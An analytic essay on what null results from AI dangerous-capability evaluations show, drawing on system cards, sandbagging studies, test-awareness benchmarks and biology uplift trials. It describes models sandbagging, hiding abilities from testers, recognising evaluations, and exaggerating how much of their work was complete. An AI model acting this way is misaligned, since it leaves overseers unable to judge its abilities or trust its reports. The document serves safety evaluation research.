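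With elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Congress extended only EPA's power to charge companies fees under the act, until December 11, 2026. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make more substantive changes.

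In 2020, the European Commission promised to revise REACH to protect people better. On April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced that the Commission had suspended the revision (Food Packaging Forum, *REACH reform suspended*, 2026). Chemical industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it. The "no data, no market" rule remains in force, but polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, will probably remain exempt from registration. The Commission can still amend REACH's annexes, which list the tests companies must supply, without putting a new law through Parliament, so the amount of evidence required could still change.

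REACH deals mainly with one substance at a time, but people are exposed to many at once, and doses that are each too small to cause a detectable effect may cause one together. Better tests of single chemicals would not solve this problem. One possible amendment would tighten the limits on individual substances to allow for combined effects, and Lorusso (2026) describes proposals for this in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* In August, the Commission's environment department drew attention to research supporting the idea, but EU law does not yet require such an adjustment.

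## What developers conclude when their tests find nothing

AI developers publish most of their null results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. By the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer claimed that their best models fell below their lower thresholds for weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the card for three models released in July, treats all three as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but finds them below High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic's main null results concern making novel weapons and automating AI research. Both are long projects for teams of skilled people, so no test of a few hours can reproduce them.

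### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel one, so that a well-resourced team would not have to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

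Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic bases this on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. The finding for Opus 5.5 is therefore only about as reliable as the one for Mythos 5.1.

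Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 includes five kinds of automated test. For each, Anthropic set a level of performance it would consider notable.

| Automated test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade safety screening | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens | All criteria met for 1 of 10 |
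| Analyzing and designing RNA sequences | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants | Exceeded |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard biology program | Exceeded |

The first three tests concern known weapons and the last two concern novel ones. In the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, each limited to two hours and a million tokens. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers among 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology, who had two to three hours. When Mythos 5.1 had more time and could read eight graded reports by an earlier model, it improved on every measure, so the ordinary version of the test understated its ability.

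Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model was below CB-2, relying mainly on people's assessments. Experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Reviewers also found that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas, settled on the same design however they prompted it, and gave optimistic plans until someone challenged them. Anthropic lists four weaknesses as disqualifying: poor ideation, poor strategic judgment, misreporting of published findings, and poor technical calibration, which includes stating rough guesses without hedging.

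In another exercise described in the same card, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organizers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. Since CB-2 is about replacing rare expertise, this is weak evidence that the model is closer to the threshold than the ratings suggest. It is weak because there were only five teams and the specialists were not world-leading.

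The elicitation was also flawed because most human testers used an earlier version of the model without its safety training, chosen because refusals would have lowered the scores. Anthropic suspects that the disqualifying weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version than in the released model. It says it readily saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but that the difference modestly reduced its confidence. For a null result, this kind of error matters most, because testing a weaker version makes the released model look safer.

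Anthropic does not say what result would have changed its conclusion about CB-2. Exceeding both notable levels for novel weapons did not change it. A rating of 4 would presumably matter, but the company does not say how many experts would have to give that rating or how many weaknesses would have to disappear.

### The next model, and the one after that

In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to test results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic ran two 16-hour planning exercises, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission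 to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The low feasibility scores are the best evidence here that the model is below CB-2, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what a world-leading specialist would score in 16 hours. If the specialist would also score 3, the low scores may reflect the short deadline or strict graders rather than the model's limits. The highest-rated submission overall came from a team of experts, and its feasibility score was no higher than 3 either. A team with a top specialist and no AI model would be a positive control.

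Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the CB-2 threshold, but he says Anthropic should state what higher number would have crossed it. He also doubts that Anthropic's method will reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

Small gains in capability can also add up when each model is judged against earlier ones. In June Anthropic called the finding that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July it judged that Opus 5 carried no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 then made modest gains over both, Opus 5.5 differed modestly from Mythos 5.1, and Mowshowitz describes Mythos 5.2 as another modest improvement. Drug regulators call this problem biocreep. If each new drug can be slightly worse than the last, a series of approvals can end with a drug that hardly works. With AI models the drift is toward more capability.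 Anthropic also compares each model with a list of weaknesses, which gives some protection, but the protection depends on the list staying fixed and on someone saying how many weaknesses must remain.

### When failing a proxy task rules out the harm

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. One of these is proxy validity. A null result is reassuring only if any model able to cause the harm would also succeed at the proxy task. In that case, a model that fails the task can't cause the harm. This doesn't follow if there is a way to cause the harm without the tested skill.

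Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has an example of each. A model crosses it if it could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could dramatically accelerate progress, which Anthropic measures as a sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, in everyday use by its staff, often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much of its work was complete, and failed to verify important claims. A model that does this regularly cannot replace a whole research staff, because nobody else would be left to check its work. Evidence that the model can't check its work reliably is therefore good evidence that it has not crossed this part of the threshold.

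The same failure does little to rule out a dramatic acceleration of research, because researchers can catch the model's mistakes. Suppose a researcher used to spend ten days on an experiment, and now an error-prone model does the work in a day and the researcher spends three days correcting it. The experiment takes four days instead of ten, even though the model would be useless on its own. To rule out acceleration, a company has to measure the pace of research directly.

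The two tests for novel weapons have a similar gap. Anthropic describes success on each as "necessary but insufficient" for the abilities that test is meant to indicate. But CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which might hire good computational biologists or use specialized software. A model could fail at sequence design and still supply the strategic advice the team lacked. The gap doesn't affect the conclusion here, because Mythos 5.1 passed both tests and Anthropic therefore couldn't rely on a failure.

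A proxy can also be invalid because its threshold for concern is too high. On the DNA screening test, even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires a model to meet every criterion for all 10 pathogens, although an attacker would need only one. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one pathogen, once. That result is below the lower level, but the level is a poor guide to danger. Anthropic doesn't rely on this result. It doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and it plans to stop using the test.

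### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic did not run its automated research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It judged acceleration instead from internal measures, many of which it keeps secret, and from a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored about 162, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 158 to 169. That put it above the historical trend but roughly on the trend since Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, and Anthropic concluded that there was no sign of *further* acceleration. This conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because if AI began to speed up the company's research in the spring, a trend line that starts then will include the speed-up and make later models look normal.

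For Opus 5.5, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. In November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was below this threshold, and he has a good case. The best estimate is below 2, but the range includes 2. The FDA would not have approved a diabetes drug on this reasoning, because it looked at the upper bound as well as the best estimate. Anthropic could reply that its threshold requires a *sustained* doubling, which one estimate can't establish. That would justify uncertainty about whether the model has crossed the threshold, but not a finding that it hasn't.

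OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement has a similar difficulty. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework defined High as an effect equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A score on a coding test can't show whether a model has that effect, because the effect also depends on conditions inside OpenAI. For example, an engineer would help a researcher who has many ideas to try more than they would help one who is waiting for computing time.

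Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and adds that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

Both findings can be true, but a large acceleration is possible even if people stay involved. If a code change that once took a person an hour now takes 20 minutes, the same staff can make three times as many changes while still handling every one. Research as a whole might still speed up very little if experiments take just as long to run, which is why the words "end-to-end" matter in Google's claim.

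Google took a useful step in April 2026 when it added a second set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, in certain domains. Its older critical capability levels identify the threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies" (Google DeepMind, 2025). It assessed Gemini 4 Argon against both sets for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for loss of control. With two levels, readers can learn whether a model falls between them, whereas with a single threshold they can learn only whether the model has reached it.

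### Have the reports improved since 2025?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that models often scored well on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the companies didn't explain why they still concluded that the models were not too dangerous. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on several biology tests. OpenAI said the model was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain how it reached that conclusion from the scores or what scores would have changed it. Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies did a poor job of bringing out their models' full abilities in tests and gave outsiders too little information to judge how much this mattered.

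The card for Mythos 5.1 answers part of this. Anthropic publishes its rating scales, gives the number of attempts on the newer automated tests, compares the model with people, and admits that the version it gave to human testers may have been worse than the final one. It also explains that, despite high scores, it did not conclude that the model had reached CB-2, because the model lacked judgment and original ideas, which the automated tests did not measure. Readers can disagree with this argument, but developers often gave none in 2025.

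The rest of the complaint still applies. The scores are again high, and Anthropic again does not say which results would have led to the opposite conclusion. As Mowshowitz puts it, "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, points out that the finding depends heavily on labor-intensive human evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was the RNA task, which Anthropic introduced in May. Human evaluations are not bad evidence, but few outsiders could repeat them, so readers have to trust the company's summary of what the experts thought.

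### Tests that keep getting harder

Critics also complain that developers never count a test result against release. In their account, developers cite a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety, but when a later model passes, they say the test was too easy to prove danger and build a harder one.

There is a legitimate reason to treat the two results differently. Failing an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous. AISI had good reason to build harder cyber ranges once models could solve the old ones.

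But weak evidence still has to count. Suppose again that 99 percent of dangerous models pass an easy test and so do half of harmless ones. If the probability that a model is dangerous was 20 percent beforehand, it is 33 percent after a pass. After passes on three such tests whose results were independent, it would be 66 percent. Real tests overlap, so the increase would be smaller. A pass would leave the probability unchanged only if the test were worthless, and then a failure wouldn't have been evidence of safety either. A developer who relied on a model's failure as evidence of safety last year can't dismiss a pass on the same test this year as uninformative.

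Anthropic has partly avoided this mistake. It holds its judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and applied the wider biology safeguards it had introduced with Mythos 5, although it had not found that either model reached CB-2. It also called the result of its saturated manipulation test inconclusive. But it updated its thresholds for both novel weapons and automated research in the months before its August risk report. There may have been good reasons, but when the tests and the thresholds both change, outsiders have difficulty telling whether a model is below a threshold because it lacks the capability or because the threshold changed.

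The wording of a null result can hide the same difficulty. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on all the cyber evaluations in its card, and that it saw "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. This is reassuring to the extent that the evaluations would have revealed such an ability. Testing a model on known types of flaw can show that it is very good at exploiting them without showing whether it could devise a new type of attack.

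### The case for judgment

Developers can fairly answer that no single test could settle these questions, and that a rule based on one score would often be wrong. Anthropic argues that automated tests are time-limited and designed to elicit particular skills, so they miss much of what happens when people use a model for real research. An expert who works with the model for hours can see why it fails. If the model keeps returning to the same design however people prompt it, that is more informative than a low score, because the same weakness would probably hold back many different projects.

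This also explains how a model can beat most experts on several tests and still be below a threshold. If developing a novel weapon takes a long list of abilities, a model that lacks one of them can't do it alone, however well it performs on the others. The argument is sound as long as the people using the model can't supply the missing ability. For CB-2, the main question is whether they can, and the crop disease exercise suggests that trained scientists can sometimes supply much of what the model lacks.

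Several weak tests can together provide fairly strong evidence. If three independent tests would each miss a dangerous model half the time and never give a false alarm, three null results are one-eighth as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, a likelihood ratio of 0.125. But Anthropic's experts, tabletop teams and research fellows generally worked with the same early version of Mythos 5.1. If there were a 20 percent chance that a fault in this version would hide the dangerous ability from all of them, the ratio would rise to 0.3, and no number of further tests on that version could bring it below 0.2. A smaller test on the final model might provide more evidence than another large one on the early version.

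Outside testing helps most when the testers don't share the developer's methods or interests. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators who tested the model before release. METR (2026) had access for 10 business days, used five tasks, and received no payment. It drafted its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic describes the external findings as consistent with its own conclusion about AI research, but METR states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR therefore provides a second opinion on how capable Opus 5.5 is, while Anthropic still decides which side of the threshold the model falls on.

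## Whether tests find capabilities known to be there

The null results in system cards would be easier to weigh if developers also reported how often their tests find an ability that the model has. Researchers can measure this by taking a model they know has an ability, making it hide the ability, and seeing whether testers can find it, much like using a positive control in a drug trial. Other researchers have measured how much a test misses when the model isn't hiding anything.

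### Planted abilities

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. The models' performance with the password showed that they had the ability. The researchers then tried to recover it without the password by training the models further.

The researchers usually recovered most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. But when the demonstrations came from a weak model, performance often stayed well below the hidden level, however many they used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, for which the company trained the model on demonstrations by an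 earlier Claude. The researchers also tried rewarding correct answers without demonstrations. This often worked for code but did much worse in mathematics when the model produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

These researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an AISI exercise in which the testers didn't know. A red team prepared five models. One sandbagged on many tests, one only on hacking challenges, and three were harmless, though two of those had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as switching languages while reasoning. A blue team had to work out which were which. It had 160 person-hours without being able to train the models, then 80 more in which it could.

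In the first phase, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It flagged the hacking sandbagger and all three harmless models, and said it would deploy only the broad sandbagger. In the second phase it got two right, catching the broad sandbagger and clearing one harmless model. But it lowered its suspicion of the hacking sandbagger to 49 percent, which counted as a miss.

| Method | Broad sandbagger | Hacking sandbagger | Harmless models |
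|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Some suspicion | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Missed | Flagged after an 8-point gain | Many false alarms |
| Probes that look for deception in a model's internal activity | Clear signal, which the team didn't trust | No useful signal | False alarms |
| Training on one correct demonstration of the same task | Ability recovered | Ability recovered, but only after the game | Some gains of about 10 points |
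| Training on demonstrations of other tasks | Useful | Not useful | Some gains |

The team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised the hacking sandbagger's score by about 35 points, and they think this increase would have exposed the model.

Newer detection methods also have problems. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a check that asks models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Two ordinary Llama models falsely confessed on three and six of the questions, though three other ordinary models did not falsely confess on any. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that neuropsychologists use on patients who may be faking a disability. A patient who scores worse than random guessing on a multiple-choice test must know some of the answers to avoid them. But small models told to underperform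 tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer, so the test would miss them. Probes also vary from model to model and have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of deception, according to the review of earlier work in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

### What these detection rates are worth

The formula that turns hit rates into evidence gives a discouraging answer for the auditing game. In the second phase the blue team flagged one of two sandbaggers and two of three harmless models. The likelihood ratio for a model that it cleared is therefore

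(1 − 1/2) / (1 − 2/3) = 1.5

Taken literally, the result means that a model was *more* likely to be a sandbagger once the blue team had cleared it. Five models are far too few to establish that, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from so small a sample. With one hit in two, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. But the result doesn't support treating clearance by such a team as evidence of safety. In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms, for a ratio of 0.5. A detection rate therefore also depends on how hard someone has tried to defeat the test.

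A developer making an inability argument has an easier job than the blue team because it only needs to know how well the model can perform, not whether the model was holding back. If training on a correct demonstration raises a harmless model's score by 10 points, the blue team has a false alarm, but the developer can use the higher score. The training did well by this standard because it recovered both hidden abilities.

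The training recovered both hidden abilities, but two is a small sample, and AISI planted both in copies of the same Llama model. The 95 percent upper bound on the share of hidden abilities that the training would miss is 78 percent, so even if it never gave a false alarm, the ratio for a null result could be as weak as 0.78. To show that the training misses fewer than one hidden ability in ten, researchers would need to recover 29 in a row, preferably in different kinds of models.

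### How much ordinary tests miss

A model can also score too low because the testers didn't give it enough time, attempts or tools. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at AISI by giving six models far more tokens than usual and letting them submit answers repeatedly (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
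|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a token budget more than 600 times larger hardly changed the scores, so a model that fails there is probably not failing for lack of tokens. But on AISI's set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a low score there is weaker evidence of inability.

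Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks in the table, by 6 to 17 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without it. Testers who allow one attempt without feedback may badly underestimate the danger from hacking, where an attacker can often see immediately whether an attempt worked.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets, so the same fixed-budget test can become less sensitive with each new generation.

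Better supporting software can also improve a model's performance. In the 72 runs in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote such software for weaker ones, which then did much better on tasks such as keeping track of what different people believe. The strong models typically needed only about five trial evaluations. An attacker with a weak model could get the same kind of help, so testers should try it too.

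### Testing the worst version of a model

OpenAI tried to rule out several of these explanations at once before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further, and OpenAI can't take it back. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tested what a skilled attacker might turn it into. They assumed the attacker had millions of dollars' worth of computing and could retrain the model, but couldn't build a similar one from scratch.

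They first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about finding errors in laboratory protocols, its weakest area. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

The ordinary model scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the human expert baseline.

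The model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests it did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one, where it was a single point ahead. In cybersecurity the training made little difference. The model's slight gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and without hints it solved none of OpenAI's simulated networks. Several other ways of improving its hacking added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which more training in hacking would not easily fix. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach its High threshold in either field.

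This is stronger evidence than an ordinary null result because a dangerous model would have had fewer ways to fail the tests. It could not have failed by refusing or from lack of practice at that kind of task, and the people training it had better methods than most attackers. The tests could still have missed dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI had no training examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, used fairly simple software around the model, and did not put back the biology data it had filtered out of the original training. Its researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges, and a well-resourced attacker working in private might be able to make that many.

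The link between the scores and the threshold is weaker than the tests themselves. METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so much depended on the fourth. When METR asked what scores would count as High, OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds internally beforehand, but did not share them.

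### Models that recognize a test

Better tools and more training help less if a model performs differently when it knows it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of AI conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. A model's score is roughly how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026, so current models may well be better.

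These figures probably overstate how often models recognize a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The figures could also be too low if the models recognized tests but hid it, which nobody has ruled out.

Much less is known about how recognizing a test affects a model's capability scores. Other researchers have changed a model's internal signs of test awareness and found that its safety-related behavior changed. But a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test does not necessarily do worse at mathematics or hacking. Recognition could even raise its score, because the model can look for ways to cheat. Li and colleagues leave open whether models act on this recognition when nobody asks them if they are being tested.

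Even a small chance of sandbagging would matter for a sensitive test. In the earlier example, a null result from a test with 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms had a ratio of 0.1. If there is a 10 percent chance that a dangerous model recognizes the test and deliberately fails it, the sensitivity drops to 81 percent and the ratio nearly doubles, to 0.19. As Kaur notes, running more tests may not help if the model uses the same strategy on all of them.

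### Clymer's conditions

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer, the lead author of *Safety Cases*, sets out what a developer would have to show. Part of the problem is that human attackers may get more out of a model than the testers did, so, as in *Safety Cases*, the testers have to be at least as good at this as the attackers. Clymer thinks 100 full-time contractors could stand in for lone terrorists, but that no team could stand in for the whole machine learning research community as its methods improve. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss has this limit, since people can apply later methods to a model they have already downloaded.

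The other part is the model itself, which may do better in use than it did in the test. If the developer relies on prompting a version of the model that it has trained to help with any request, it has to defend three claims:

1. It has listed the plausible ways in which the model might underperform, such as sandbagging, reluctance to do harm, or copying how a person would do the task when the model knows a better way.
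2. The training to be helpful has removed most of them. This is believable for a general reluctance to do harm, which would also appear during that training.
3. The rest are unlikely.

Sandbagging makes the third claim hard to support, because a model could sandbag on only the few tests that matter most. Clymer suggests checking whether the model can come up with sandbagging strategies, whether its scores break from the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails easy questions while solving hard ones. At the time of writing, Clymer thought models could not yet sandbag so selectively. The last check may miss some sandbagging, because the broad sandbagger's pattern of scores in the auditing game did not look suspicious.

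A developer who can't show that sandbagging is unlikely can train the model on the dangerous task itself. The argument then needs three different claims:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also do so on the training tasks.
2. The training penalizes underperformance.
3. Underperformance goes away when training penalizes it.

In Clymer's example of how the first claim can fail, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains a model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the test tasks, it would never have been trained to stop. The evidence is mixed on whether training on some tasks reveals hidden capabilities on others. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the subjects had different passwords. In the auditing game, training on other tasks did not expose the model that sandbagged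 only on hacking. It is safer to train on examples of the same task as the test.

The second claim requires demonstrations at least as good as the model's best work, or graders who can recognize that work. Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from GPT-4 to unlock much smaller models in several of their experiments, and AISI's blue team used a demonstration from a stronger Claude model. This requirement will get harder to meet, because a company testing the world's most capable model has no stronger model to copy from, and on some tasks it may have no human expert who can do better than the model.

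The third claim is plausible because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn, but Clymer still sees ways for it to fail. There may be too few demonstrations, or the model may sandbag so rarely that correcting it hardly improves its training score. If the developer uses rewards instead of demonstrations, a model could avoid ever trying its best strategy, so training would never reward that strategy. Clymer also discusses models that deliberately interfere with their own training, but regards this as speculative and more worrying in far more capable systems.

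### Is a planted weakness like a natural one?

All the experiments with hidden abilities rely on the assumption that a model trained to hide something resembles one that came to hide it for other reasons. Planted weaknesses may be too easy to remove, because a password is a simple switch and a natural weakness might depend on the situation in complicated ways. In the password experiments, the researchers had also usually trained the models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models that had hidden abilities from the start, unlocking them still worked but took two to four times as much data.

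Planted weaknesses may also be harder to find than real ones. AISI's red team set out to defeat the blue team and trained the sandbagging directly into its models, so they did not have to reason about it. A model that sandbagged for its own purposes might, at least for now, write down a plan that testers could read. Taylor and colleagues accept that real sandbaggers could be easier to detect for this reason, or harder if they adapted to the testers' efforts.

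Clymer thinks the difference may not matter much, because training should remove underperformance whatever its cause, and success on several quite different planted weaknesses would be fairly strong evidence of this. That seems right for abilities that people can already demonstrate. It is also a good reason to take the blue team's failures seriously, since a developer whose testers can't find a planted ability has little basis for claiming they would find a natural one. But researchers can plant only an ability they already know how to bring out, because otherwise they couldn't check that it was there. These experiments therefore can't measure how likely a test is to find an ability that nobody has ever brought out.

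## What trials with human participants found and could have found

Tests of a model on its own leave out the person who would use it. A model that knows a great deal of biology may be little help to a beginner who can't tell its good advice from its bad. An uplift trial measures the help directly. Researchers give some people an AI model, give others only the internet, and compare how well they do the same work. This is the closest AI counterpart of a clinical trial, and interpreting a null result likewise requires knowing how large a difference the trial could have missed.

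### The first studies and "no effect"

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students had five hours to answer questions about creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and half had only the internet. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive. A 2024 RAND study used small groups and reached a similar conclusion, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

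Some readers took these results to mean that GPT-4 did not help. A forum post about the study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although its author noted that 25 people per group were too few to reveal small effects. A newsletter item titled *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* described GPT-4 as no riskier than an online search.

A study with 25 people in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. With a difference that large, the average GPT-4 user would outscore nearly four in five people working without it. On one stage of the exercise, 4 of 25 experts succeeded with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it, but in a study this small, even that fourfold difference could be luck.

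Critics also objected to OpenAI's statistics. OpenAI had corrected for making many comparisons, which reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect. In a safety test, missing a real effect is usually the worse mistake. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the study that GPT-4 significantly improved total accuracy across all participants. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, added that real attackers could work in teams and take much longer.

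Walsh thought the study could also have overstated the risk. It tested whether people could find information, so even a clear benefit would not have shown that they could make anything with it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

To find that out, researchers have to put novices in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done such work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest trial so far, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit Active Site.

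The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks using harmless materials. Three of these tasks, the core tasks, stood in for the main steps in rebuilding a virus. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

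| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

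None of these differences was significant, but the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to all five together. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was about 85 percent. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

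These are good reasons to think AI helped somewhat, but they deserve less weight than the main outcome because Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

### What the trial could have detected

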